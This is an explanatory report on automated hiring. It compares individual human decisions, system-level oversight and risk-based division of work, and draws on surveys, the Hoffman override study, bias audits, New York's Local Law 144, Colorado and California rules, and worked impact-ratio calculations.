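# Human and automated decisions in hiring: first contact, high-risk access and accountable oversight

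## How hiring is automated, and two meanings of access

Automated hiring is the use of software to carry out or inform the steps by which an employer finds, assesses and takes on workers. Some of this software is old and simple, such as an online form that rejects anyone who says they lack a required licence. Newer tools use machine learning, often the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to rank thousands of CVs or conduct spoken interviews. At most employers, people still work alongside the software, but their role ranges from reading every application to answering occasional complaints. Employers, regulators and researchers disagree about which steps need a person, and much of the disagreement arises because they are discussing different steps.

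Employers automate mainly because of volume. iCIMS (2026), a company that sells recruiting software, surveyed more than 400 recruiting leaders and practitioners in the United States. Half said their main reason for adopting AI was efficiency, while 28% mainly wanted better decisions. Ashby's *Recruiter Productivity* (2026) reports that recruiters now handle 291 applications for every hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021 (121 on Ashby's own chart). Ashby also sells recruiting software, but its dataset is large, with more than 100 million applications over five years according to HR Dive, a trade news site. *The application explosion* (Tyler, 2026) reports a similar rise among British graduate employers, from 38 applications per vacancy two decades ago to 140, based on the Institute of Student Employers (ISE) survey. These averages may have stopped rising. Ashby's figure peaked at 319 at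 the end of 2024, and the ISE figure has stayed at 140 for two years.

Averages like this describe few vacancies. Royle (2026), in *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants*, reported about 254 applicants per job on the hiring platform Greenhouse. Its chief executive, Daniel Chait, said that famous companies draw tens of thousands of applicants, while similar but obscure ones may draw very few. Metaview, another vendor, found a median of 11 applications per role in one pooled dataset, with a quarter of roles receiving two or fewer and the top tenth receiving 249 or more. At many vacancies, then, one person could read every application in an afternoon, and the argument from volume does not apply. Most applicants still probably face long queues, because the vacancies with long queues account for most applications.

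Estimates of how many employers use AI vary with who is surveyed. In the iCIMS survey, 69% of companies used it somewhere in recruiting, but only 18% used it broadly. *The Real Impact of AI in HR* (House, 2026) reported 27%, much lower than the 69%, from a survey of more than 1,900 human resources (HR) professionals by SHRM, their American professional body. Sixty percent of the largest organisations used AI somewhere in HR, compared with about a third of small ones. iCIMS is a vendor, and its sample of recruiting specialists will lean towards AI users. The survey question is also a problem, since 58% of the leaders in the iCIMS survey were unclear about the difference between AI and ordinary automation.

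### One application, step by step

Software may shape a job before applicants see the advert. For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 US recruiters in late 2025. One recruiter described how Google's Gemini transcribes his conversation with the hiring manager and turns it into interview questions and scoring rubrics that need little further work from him. Other tools write the advert or search professional networks for people to invite. The hiring manager still decides whether to open a vacancy and roughly what the job is for.

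When the applicant then makes first contact, a chatbot often replies. *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* (Li, Lassiter and colleagues, 2021) already described chatbots as a common first point of contact, used to check minimum requirements. In the iCIMS survey, 54% of respondents used AI to communicate with candidates, including answering questions, sending reminders and finding a time to talk. A recruiter handles whatever the chatbot cannot.

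Employers next apply knock-out rules, fixed conditions that automatically reject applicants who don't meet them. Employers told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, that they ask yes-or-no questions about the right to work or a necessary qualification and filter out anyone who gives the wrong answer. In *Key findings*, the ICO does not count the result of such a question as a decision, because the software applies a static rule without evaluating anything. A person exercises judgement earlier, when choosing the rule. If an insurer requires a driving licence for a desk job, the software will reject every applicant without one.

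An applicant who passes the rules may get a fit score, which is a number, colour or rank that represents suitability. Screening is the most common use of AI in the iCIMS survey, at 58%. The software extracts jobs and skills from the CV and compares them with the job description. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) puts the speed at about one CV per second, so 291 applications take under five minutes. Scores can also come from games, questionnaires or written answers. The ICO described a company that gets around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places and asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to take a personality assessment. A person might set the pass mark and never see the applicants below it. Tyler found employers using automated threshold scores to decide who progresses, and moving them earlier in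 the process.

Practice has changed fastest in the first interview. In older systems, applicants record answers to set questions and software scores the transcript, whereas an AI interviewer holds the conversation itself. Greenhouse surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries and found that 41% already used AI interviews, according to The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026). In the survey behind Greenhouse's *AI interviews in hiring*, 63% of US job seekers said they had been through one. Neither figure measures how well these interviews choose candidates. Both should be read with some caution, because Greenhouse sells hiring software and Chait wants every applicant to have an AI interview. The Irish Times also reports that only five applications in 100 reach an interview and that AI filters reject the vast majority of the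 rest, but it gives no figure to support the claim about filters.

Recruiters usually draw up the shortlist, but often from material that software has prepared. One recruiter whom Surati and colleagues interviewed gives the hiring manager AI summaries of his interviews, and said that people very rarely go back to the transcript. Human judgment at this step also depends partly on who reads the application, so it is not a fixed standard for judging the software. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) asked 1,725 people with hiring experience to choose between pairs of invented CVs. Those who used AI a lot favoured candidates with AI skills far more strongly than those who seldom used it did.

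After that, people do more of the work for a while. A manager meets the applicant, perhaps with software taking notes, and decides whether to hire them. Before the offer becomes final, the employer or a checking firm confirms identity, references and, where the law allows, any criminal record. Software can compare a face with a passport photograph and search databases, but a person has to sort out what does not match, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name. The manager or a recruiter then settles the pay and start date and makes the offer.

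Writing about hiring gives the least attention to the last step, in which the new employee gets accounts, passwords, a headset and a laptop. In many firms, an entry in the personnel system starts this step, and other software assigns permissions by job title. Nobody checks again who the person is unless a rule requires it.

### Access to the job and access through the job

All the steps up to the offer concern access to the job, meaning whether an applicant advances or is hired. Issuing accounts and equipment concerns access through the job, meaning the systems, data, money, premises and vulnerable people a hired person can reach. Identity and background checks serve both. Decisions about either kind of access can go wrong through wrongful rejection, which turns away a suitable and honest applicant, or wrongful admission, which hires or gives access to someone unsuitable or dishonest.

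If the filter rejects the call-centre applicant's good CV because it lacks a keyword, the applicant loses a wage. The insurer loses almost nothing, since it has a couple of hundred other applicants, and it never discovers the mistake because it never sees the people it rejected do the job. The harm can also accumulate. Isabel Fernández-Mateo's research, as described in London Business School's *Why we still need human insight when hiring*, found that frequent rejection makes people, particularly women, less likely to apply again. Only 21% of recruiters were very confident that their systems were not weeding out qualified candidates, according to Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026). The opposite mistake at this step, letting a weak applicant through, takes up half an hour of somebody's time at the insurer. Even if the insurer hires her, she might see one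 customer's record at a time under supervision, and the insurer can end her probation.

Now suppose the insurer is hiring a systems administrator, who will control everyone else's accounts and could copy the customer database, switch off the logs and delete the backups. A good candidate who is wrongly rejected loses a job, much as the call-centre applicant did. But if the insurer mistakenly hires someone dishonest, he can do that damage on his first morning, harming both the insurer and customers who had no say in the hiring, and dismissing him afterwards will not bring the data back.

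Let *p* be the probability that an applicant is dishonest or unsuitable, *R* the harm of a wrongful rejection and *A* the harm of a wrongful admission. Refusing does less expected harm than accepting when *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *R*/(*R* + *A*). If the two harms are equal, the employer should refuse only when the applicant is more likely than not to be dishonest or unsuitable. If wrongful admission is 99 times worse, a probability above 1% is enough. These ratios are invented, and real employers can only guess at theirs. If the first ratio applies to the call-centre job and the second to the administrator's passwords, a 5% suspicion is too low to justify refusing the call-centre applicant but high enough to justify withholding the passwords for now.

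"Not yet" matters because the employer can also stop and check. A check that always finds the truth is worth up to the expected harm of the better of the two blind choices. With a 5% suspicion, that is 0.05*R* for the call-centre applicant and 0.95*R* for the administrator, or 19 times as much. Expensive human attention therefore seems to belong at the administrator decision. But the harm of wrongful rejection falls on the applicant, and an employer that counts only its own losses will set *R* close to zero and refuse people on the slightest doubt. The case for having a person review rejected applicants therefore has to rest on fairness or law, not on the employer's self-interest.

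The distinction is between decisions, not between jobs. The administrator's CV also goes through a filter, and the main danger at that stage is again wrongful rejection, because passing a CV screen doesn't give anyone system access. A call-centre worker who can reset customers' passwords or redirect payments carries some of the administrator's risk.

The phrase "high-risk" has two meanings here. In ordinary speech, a high-risk decision is one that could do great harm. In EU law, "high-risk" is a category under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and it includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. A CV filter for call-centre jobs can therefore be legally high-risk even if anyone it wrongly lets through could do almost no damage. A script that gives each new administrator full control of the network probably falls outside the employment category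 because it doesn't assess anyone, but it is the riskiest part of the process in the ordinary sense.

### What a person's involvement can mean

Nearly every employer will say that people remain involved, but this can mean very different things. A person may decide each case, with software gathering facts or making a recommendation, and nothing happens to the applicant until that person has considered the file. A person may monitor a system that acts by itself, and step in if necessary. Or a person may review a decision only if the applicant asks after hearing the outcome. These arrangements catch different mistakes. Someone monitoring totals may notice that hardly any older applicants are getting through, but will not notice one misread CV. A reviewer on request can correct that error, but only if the applicant suspects one and complains.

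All of these are in use. The Singapore National Employers Federation polled 1,000 employers about AI across HR, and The Business Times' *Nearly half of employers using AI in HR deploy it for recruitment* (2026) reported the results for nearly 3,000 uses. AI only supplied information in 14% of these uses and recommended options in 36%. In 35%, it made a decision that a person then had to approve, reject or override (make a decision that differs from the system's). In the other 15%, it decided without prior sign-off, mostly in routine or high-volume work such as CV screening. Of the employers that allowed this, 97% had named someone who could reverse the result. Review on request has legal backing in some places. The ICO's *Introduction* describes a right to human intervention in solely automated decisions. According to the law firm BCLP's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), Colorado will require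 employers to offer human review after an adverse outcome from January 2027, where commercially reasonable.

An employer's beliefs about its own hiring process are weak evidence of how the process works. The ICO contacted 37 employers during 2025, and most thought it unlikely that they were making solely automated decisions. It concluded that 16 of them probably were. The ICO had picked employers likely to use such tools, so the proportion can't be applied to employers in general, but the errors it found were all overestimates of human involvement. The problem was most noticeable at rejection. If a recruiter reads only the top 50 names on a ranked list, the ranking alone determines the outcome for everyone below them. Those people's rejections involve no meaningful human involvement, which requires someone to consider the case with the authority, information, time and competence to change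 the outcome before it takes effect.

Even a person who looks at the case may add little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It can affect even a reviewer with full authority to disagree, because she needs a reason of her own to use that authority. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that she did not need to double-check whom her filter had removed. Another said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants that an AI agent had approved, and that she still felt in control. Twenty-two interviews cannot establish how common this is. In the iCIMS survey, recruiters' judgement prevails over AI recommendations in 58% of organisations when the two conflict, but a conflict arises only if the recruiter has already formed a judgement.

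There are three views on how to divide hiring decisions between people and software. The first is that a person should decide on every candidate and software should only prepare the file. The second is that people should supervise the system through testing, audits, monitoring and appeals, rather than decide each case. The third is that the work should be divided by risk, so that software handles routine contact and a stated rule sends a case to a person when identity or intent is doubtful or access is sensitive.

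## The case for a human decision about every candidate

Under the strict version of this view, an employer may not reject or advance an applicant until a person has considered them. Software may still answer questions, schedule interviews and organize documents. The groups closest to this view mostly ask for a little less. Privacy campaigners want applicants to have notice, explanations and a way to challenge a decision. Trade unions want human control over discipline and dismissal, and some legal scholars consider human oversight part of what makes a decision fair. Together, they give four reasons for involving a person, and those reasons support quite different amounts of human work.

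### Four arguments

People can notice relevant facts that nobody thought to build into the system. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives the example of a student who keeps failing exams. A rigid standard counts only the failures, but a teacher who talks to the student may discover a learning disability, an undiagnosed mental health problem, or siblings at home who need care. A two-year gap in a CV may have a similar explanation. Automated tools can also miss something obvious. The journalist Hilke Schellmann got consistently high scores from one hiring tool while reading out an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026).

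This argument assumes that nobody can list every relevant fact in advance. That is surely true, but it counts more heavily against keyword filters and older video tools than against current language models, which can take in an explanation of a career gap without a rule about career gaps. So the argument has to be that people handle unusual cases better than the software does. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge three reasons to doubt this: overseers may rely too much on the system, have too little time, or know too little to challenge it. The committee also quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that accurately predicting people's social behaviour is not a solvable technical problem, but recruiters make predictions too. Even if people do handle unusual cases better, the argument requires a human decision only before a refusal, because overlooking a point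 in an applicant's favour does her no harm if she advances anyway. The application form also has to leave room for unusual facts, or the reviewer may never see them.

A person can also give reasons and answer questions about them. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026), EPIC, a Washington privacy centre, and two allied groups told Colorado officials preparing rules on automated decisions that companies should disclose, in plain language, the specific personal data behind an adverse decision, so that the person affected could spot a mistake. Software can supply most of that information, and a knock-out rule gives one of the clearest possible reasons. But an applicant can't argue with software, so this argument for a human decision depends on the premise that whoever gives the reason must be able to hear a reply and change the result.

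A person should be involved promptly when a candidate is refused. Colorado's law can allow a company 60 days to correct a violation, and EPIC and its allies point out that someone else has probably got the job by then. But a human decision doesn't guarantee that candidates will be told why they were rejected. Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025), which the ICO commissioned, reports that jobseekers often complained that rejection emails were vague and gave no specific reason.

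The argument from responsibility begins with software's lack of legal personality. Corrêa and colleagues note that liability exists to compensate victims and deter wrongdoing, and a program cannot pay damages or be deterred by them. But a company can, whether it rejected people by hand or by machine, so the argument needs a stronger premise, that someone should answer for each decision and not only for the choice of system. This premise has some merit, because when an applicant asks why she came 51st, the recruiter can point to the vendor and the vendor can point to the employer's settings. But a named manager who answers for the pass mark would solve much of that problem without reviewing individual applications. A recruiter who signs 500 refusals in an afternoon takes the blame without having had much control, and EPIC and its allies dismiss that kind of involvement as a "rubber stamp".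 Responsibility therefore requires someone to be answerable for each refusal, but perhaps not a separate human decision in every case.

The fourth argument is that judgement by a person is itself a form of respect. Unions in California used the slogan "bosses should have souls", according to the employers' law firm Fisher Phillips. A statement released by Sen. McNerney's office in support of a later bill appealed to "the dignity of work". EPIC and its allies argue that people lose some self-determination to an algorithm even when it leaves them with an option as good as a human would have. Better software would not resolve this complaint, because it isn't about mistakes. Corrêa and colleagues similarly suggest that societies might choose to keep people involved even if machines could do all the overseeing.

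The premise here is that a person who understands what it is to be refused can treat the applicant as a person when refusing her, and that a score cannot. If that is right, it applies at every stage where the applicant is judged, including the stages she passes, which gives it a wider scope than any of the other three arguments. It is also the hardest to test, and a recruiter who glances at a CV for ten seconds isn't obviously showing the applicant respect. Some applicants would rather not be judged by a person. One of Revealing Reality's participants imagined an interviewer whose "face drops" at a candidate's age or sex, and thought a machine would at least be consistent. If the aim is to respect applicants, it seems odd to impose a human judge on those who don't want one, and it might be better to let them choose.

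### What applicants and the public want

Polls show wide unease, though how wide depends a good deal on the question. On 30 July 2026 YouGov (2026) asked whether it was acceptable or unacceptable for employers to use AI "to help narrow down job applicants for roles". Of 4,926 adults in Great Britain, 64% called it unacceptable, according to TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI*. In middle-class households 30% found it acceptable, compared with 20% in working-class ones. The question didn't specify what the AI does or whether a person looks at the applicants it sets aside, so people who object only to fit scores would give the same answer as people who object to any filter.

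In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on use of AI in hiring* (2023), 41% of about 11,000 US adults opposed using AI to review applications, while 71% opposed letting it make the final decision. Tech Brew's *Survey finds most Americans say no to use of AI in hiring* (2023) reported that about two-thirds would not want to apply for a job if the employer used AI in hiring decisions. YouGov found much more opposition at the early stage than Pew did, but the surveys differ in country, year and wording, so the gap is poor evidence of a trend.

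Revealing Reality's study is much smaller, with 33 recent job applicants in four online groups, but the discussions lasted about two hours and the researchers introduced automation step by step. Most participants were comfortable with a filter for basic requirements, and many saw it as simple administration. They saw some value in software that shortlists by skills or keywords, provided a person stayed in control, but worried that it would miss good people who used the wrong words. Most disliked scored games and assessments, and everyone reacted badly to a process with no person in it. Almost all wanted a person to make the final decision, with spot checks at earlier stages. That is much less than a human decision about every candidate. One participant came close to wanting that, and thought it "a waste of time" for a person to check software's results when they "could have just looked in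 the first place".

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* is too broad when it cites this research to say that people were generally comfortable with automated CV filtering. Participants accepted a filter that checks plain facts, such as whether the right documents arrived on time, and few CV filters on the market are that limited. The groups can't show how common an opinion is, but they suggest that many of YouGov's 64% might accept a knock-out rule if someone described one to them.

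Companies in the recruitment trade have found similar unease. The job board Totaljobs surveyed 2,002 UK workers, and Browne Jacobson, a law firm, reports that 62% felt uncomfortable applying where the entire process was AI-driven. Staffmark, a staffing firm with an interest in the answer, polled more than 3,000 workers on a scale from 0 for an all-digital hiring process to 100 for an all-human one. The result was 71, according to HRD's *'Not a chatbot'*. In Greenhouse's survey of 2,950 active jobseekers, 30% of those in the UK said they had abandoned an application process because it included an AI interview, yet few wanted to get rid of such interviews, according to HR Grapevine's *'Making a bad system worse'* (2026). YouGov's question did not mention any trade-offs, and people who want a human reader might answer differently if it meant a longer wait or a limit on how many jobs they could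 apply for.

### The "No Robo Bosses" bills

Unions in California turned part of this view into legislation. Their first attempt, SB 7 of 2025, covered hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. HR Dive reported that he shared the concern about unregulated systems but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would have applied to even innocuous tools, and to restrictions he considered too broad.

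Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 7, introduced a narrower bill, SB 947, in 2026. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. The bill passed the Senate 28 to 10 and the Assembly 53 to 14, and Newsom signed it on 30 September. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored it, welcomed the signing of this and several related bills as a way to "ensure human control over this technology".

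SB 947 does not give job applicants a human decision. Its duties to notify employees and describe their data concern disciplinary and termination decisions, according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the duty of human review has the same limits. From 1 July 2027, an employer that relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee must have a person corroborate the output. The reviewer can use the underlying information or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the June draft would have required an independent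 investigation and protected contractors as well as employees.

Corroboration takes more than a look at the file, because the reviewer has to find support for the machine's conclusion, not just see nothing wrong with it. But the duty arises only when a decision is about to harm the employee, which fits the arguments about missed facts and reasons better than the argument about respect. Corroboration is also much easier to carry out in dismissal than in hiring. A firm might dismiss a handful of people in a year, with records and colleagues to consult about each, but reject several hundred strangers for a single post.

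### The hours it takes

TechRadar quoted Maxine Bligh of the Recruitment and Employment Confederation, a British trade body, as calling AI tools "helpful, even essential" for a huge volume of applications. How essential they are depends on how long a person would take to read the applications. Reading 1,000 applications takes about 33 hours at two minutes each, or 100 hours at six minutes each, which is two and a half 40-hour weeks. If the reader's time costs £30 an hour (an assumed figure), the total is £1,000 at two minutes each and £3,000 at six.

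Whether that is too much depends on how many people the employer is hiring. The company that told the ICO about 10,000 applications for 100 places would need between 333 and 1,000 hours to read them. That is roughly eight to 25 weeks of one recruiter's time, but only three to ten hours for each place. At Ashby's average of 291 applications per hire, it would be roughly 10 to 29 hours. This doesn't seem excessive for a post that somebody may hold for years, and many employers that say they receive too many applications could probably spend two minutes on each. But two minutes may not be long enough to notice the unusual fact that was the reason for having a person read the application. Interviewing every applicant would take much longer, since half an hour with each of 1,000 applicants comes to 500 hours.

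Requiring a person to review only refusals saves almost no time at this stage, because nearly everyone is refused. If 50 of the 1,000 applicants advance, someone still has to consider the other 950, which takes 95 hours at six minutes each. Knock-out rules can save much more. If 400 applicants lack a licence the job really requires, and the employer lets software reject them, reading time falls from 100 hours to 60. Most of Revealing Reality's participants would have accepted this use of software.

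Supporters of human decisions can also reply that an employer doesn't have to take 1,000 applications. It could close the vacancy after 200 and read those properly in 20 hours. But this favours whoever applies fastest, probably including people who apply for everything. One of Revealing Reality's participants had "just been pressing Quick Apply to most jobs", and another put the response rate to direct applications at about 1%. When so few applications get a response, it makes sense to send more, which lengthens the queue for everyone. Limiting how many applications each person can send would address this more directly, but only a job platform could impose that limit, because a single employer sees only its own vacancies.

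A lottery removes the advantage of applying early. The employer keeps the vacancy open until the deadline, draws 200 of the 1,000 applications at random and has a person read those. The risk of missing every good candidate depends on how rare they are. If 100 of the applicants could do the job well, the draw will contain about 20 of them. If only ten could, there is about an 11% chance that it contains none, and if only three could, about 51%. A lottery is therefore a reasonable way to fill a call-centre job, which many applicants could do well, but a poor way to find a specialist.

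It also leaves 800 people whose applications nobody has read. Anyone who wants a person to consider each applicant's circumstances would find that hard to accept. Someone who mainly objects to machines judging people might accept it, because the 800 haven't been judged at all. The employer can at least tell them exactly why they didn't get further. Many of the jobseekers in Revealing Reality's research learned less than that from their rejection emails.

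## The case for supervising the system instead of each decision

Supporters of system-level oversight want people to set the criteria and the pass mark, test the software before using it, watch who gets through, and reopen a case when an applicant appeals. They don't want a recruiter to spend 95 hours checking 950 refusals, because they think checking every file costs a lot and makes employers and applicants overconfident in the result.

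Suppose the software refuses 950 applicants and is wrong about 5% of them, or roughly 47 people. A recruiter who spends five hours reading 50 of those refusals, chosen at random, has a 92% chance of finding at least one mistake, assuming she recognises it. She will probably find only two or three, but if the mistakes share a cause, such as a missing keyword, the employer can correct the rule and run all 950 applications again. It can't correct a tired recruiter's mistakes that way. Sampling helps much less with mistakes that have no common cause, including the unusual cases that most worry supporters of individual decisions. It also may not satisfy the law, since the ICO doesn't count human input at the design stage as involvement in the decision.

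### When recruiters overrule a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), a study that predates large language models, suggests that individual judgement can make hiring worse. It used records of nearly 266,000 hires at 15 firms, all for one kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms made about a third of these hires after introducing an online test. The test asked about technical skills, personality and situations at work, and gave each applicant a green, yellow or red score. Recruiters saw the colour but could still hire whomever they preferred.

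After the firms introduced the test, new hires stayed in the job just over 25% longer, by the study's estimate, than they would have without it. This mattered to the firms because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then counted an override for each pair of applicants in which a recruiter hired a yellow over a green, or a red over a yellow or green. They divided each recruiter's total by the most overrides that recruiter could have made with the same applicants. Suppose a recruiter fills five jobs from ten green and ten yellow applicants, hiring four greens and one yellow. She has passed over six greens for that yellow, which makes six overrides. Hiring five yellows would have made 50, so her override rate is 12%. The average in the study was 22%.

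A recruiter might overrule the test because she learned something useful in the interview, or because the applicant shares her hobbies. Hoffman and colleagues found that recruiters who overruled it more often made worse hires. When a recruiter's override rate was one standard deviation higher (roughly ten percentage points), the people she hired stayed in the job for about 6% less time. They don't seem to have made up for it by working faster, because the six firms with data on hourly output showed no clear link between output and overrides. The study's model defines bias as the weight a recruiter gives to anything other than an applicant's worth to the firm. In that model, unbiased recruiters who overrule the test more often should make better hires, because they do so only when their own information outweighs it.

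The result is hard to interpret because nobody assigned recruiters at random to follow or ignore the test, and the records don't include job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down and the recruiter then hired a yellow one, the data would show an override that never happened. The green applicants that month may also have been unusually weak. Hoffman and colleagues tried to address this by comparing recruiters at the same location who had similar applicants, and the pattern also held where there were at least as many green applicants as jobs. They also compared people hired through overrides with higher-scoring applicants who were passed over that month but hired later. Green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, but only 4% longer than the yellow ones, and the 4% estimate is too noisy to rely on. This comparison leaves out applicants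 who were never hired, and nobody knows how they would have done.

So recruiters who often overruled this test probably had bad reasons at least some of the time. That doesn't show that firms should remove the recruiter, because a person made every hire in the study, including the better hires after the test was introduced. Hoffman and colleagues expect a manager's own impressions to be more valuable in complex jobs, and they mention a cap on overrides as a compromise.

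Later work suggests that the choice of software matters just as much. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) built CV-screening algorithms using data on professional-services recruiting at a Fortune 500 company. A conventional algorithm, trained on past outcomes, chose interviewees who were more likely to be hired than those the company had chosen, but far fewer of them were Black or Hispanic. An algorithm that also favoured applicants whose prospects were uncertain, to learn about them, improved both the hiring rate and diversity. The measure of quality was whether the company eventually hired the person, which still depended on human judgement later in the process.

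Adding software to human judgement can also increase discrimination. A 2024 study of a large company by Bursell and Roumbanis found more discrimination when people worked from algorithmic recommendations than when they judged alone (cited in Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*).

### Discrimination by employers

Supporters of system-level oversight also point out that ordinary hiring is discriminatory. Correspondence experiments measure this by sending employers fictitious applications that are equally strong but differ in a detail such as the race suggested by the name. In one of the largest, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. Employers contacted about 25% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23% of those with distinctively Black names. The gap varied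 a lot between companies, and the worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost. Companies with more centralised recruiting tended to discriminate less, which fits the case for common rules, although it is only a correlation.

Bommasani and colleagues note that some of the employers used screening algorithms, so this wasn't a test of human judgment alone. But software can't be the main explanation for a problem this old. A 2017 review by Quillian and colleagues of US field experiments going back to 1989 found no decline in hiring discrimination against Black applicants.

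A gap of about two percentage points means roughly one lost contact for every 50 applications from Black applicants. Nobody can see that gap without adding up the results of many applications, and the recruiter responsible may not know she is causing it. This is a good reason to monitor outcomes, whether a person or a program reads the CVs.

### Human oversight as false comfort

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that policies requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies, which assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green concludes from experiments on reviewers that people mostly can't do this reliably. The requirement then makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor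 can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

Green concludes that institutions must justify using the tool at all, so his argument doesn't support keeping it and simply dropping the reviewer. He wants agencies to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that any proposed human oversight works, and to put that evidence to public review before they adopt the algorithm. His proposal concerns governments, and a private employer has no obvious equivalent of public review, but the requirement to show that the algorithm suits the decision carries over easily. If an employer can't show that scores from recorded interviews predict performance in the job, it shouldn't use them, whether or not a recruiter signs off the results. The need for this evidence is also a problem for system-level oversight that begins only after the employer has bought the software.

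Business groups, by contrast, treat a person's involvement as a reason to regulate the tool less. Colorado's law applies when software "materially influences" an important decision. In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to exempt general-purpose AI that summarises, translates, drafts or organises information while a person keeps full authority to decide. He argued that a person may reach the same conclusion as the software from separate evidence, so agreement doesn't prove influence. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, also asked for an exemption. Both groups have an interest in the outcome, since the Chamber represents businesses that would have to comply and CCIA's members include AI developers.

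Crenshaw is more specific about cost. The draft rules would stop reviewers from using automated help, which he says could make review extremely slow for a company with thousands of refusals. They would also require a reviewer who isn't a subordinate of the original decision-maker, and a small firm may not have one. He is also right that agreeing with the software doesn't mean a reviewer has failed to think.

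An exemption for translation seems reasonable, but tools that "only inform" a decision are harder to define. CCIA accepts that software has a material influence if it ranks applicants and the employer interviews only those at the top. Its example of a harmless tool drafts an interview summary, which the manager then reviews afresh alongside independent notes. Some managers will do that, but others will probably read only the summary.

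CCIA also suggests asking whether the outcome would stay the same without the software in "the substantial majority of cases". This is a poor test for hiring, because most applicants are refused anyway. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants advance, and a completely different 50 would have advanced without the software. Only 100 applicants would have had a different outcome, so the result is unchanged in 90% of cases even though the software determined the entire shortlist. Exempting a tool would also remove the law's duties to explain refusals and offer a review, which applicants need in order to appeal under system-level oversight.

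### How an outcome audit works

An outcome audit compares how often applicants from different groups advance. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, and dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, and a lower ratio doesn't by itself prove that the employer broke the law.

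If only 38 women had advanced, the ratio would be 0.76, but with so few applicants this could easily be luck. A standard check divides the gap between the two rates by the typical size of a gap produced by chance:

*z* = (0.50 − 0.38) / √(0.44 × 0.56 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.7

Here 0.44 is the selection rate for all 200 applicants and 0.56 is the rate of refusal. Auditors usually look for a *z* of at least 1.96 in either direction, which chance alone would produce about one time in 20. With 1,000 men, 1,000 women and the same selection rates, *z* would be 5.4. Few vacancies attract 2,000 applicants, so auditors have good reason to combine data from several jobs or employers.

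But combining data from different jobs can hide disparities within each job. Suppose a filter advances 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants for a call-centre job, then 40 of 100 white applicants and 60 of 100 Black applicants for a claims job. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.67, but the combined selection rate is 50% for both groups.

Bommasani and colleagues found something similar in real records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. Overall, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a comfortable ratio of 0.90. But 10.6% of the individual positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. If the software had recommended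 Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications would have got through. These disparities appeared even though pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model it built, so an employer can't rely only on tests done before the software goes into use.

### What happened in New York

New York City requires audits like this. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

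Few employers have published audits. Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work at the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 by November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer can conclude that it has nothing to audit because a recruiter has the final say. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) points out that a missing audit therefore doesn't show that an employer broke the law. Colorado could have the same problem if it exempts tools whenever a person keeps full authority.

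Of the published audits, 53% contain at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The larger problem is that many of the ratios could be too high or too low, because in 83% of the audits the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, for a ratio of 0.9, but the auditor doesn't know the sex of another 40 applicants. If all 40 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 140 and the ratio would fall to 0.64. If all 40 were women and all advanced, it would rise to 1.21. Using this method, which they acknowledge relies on an extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

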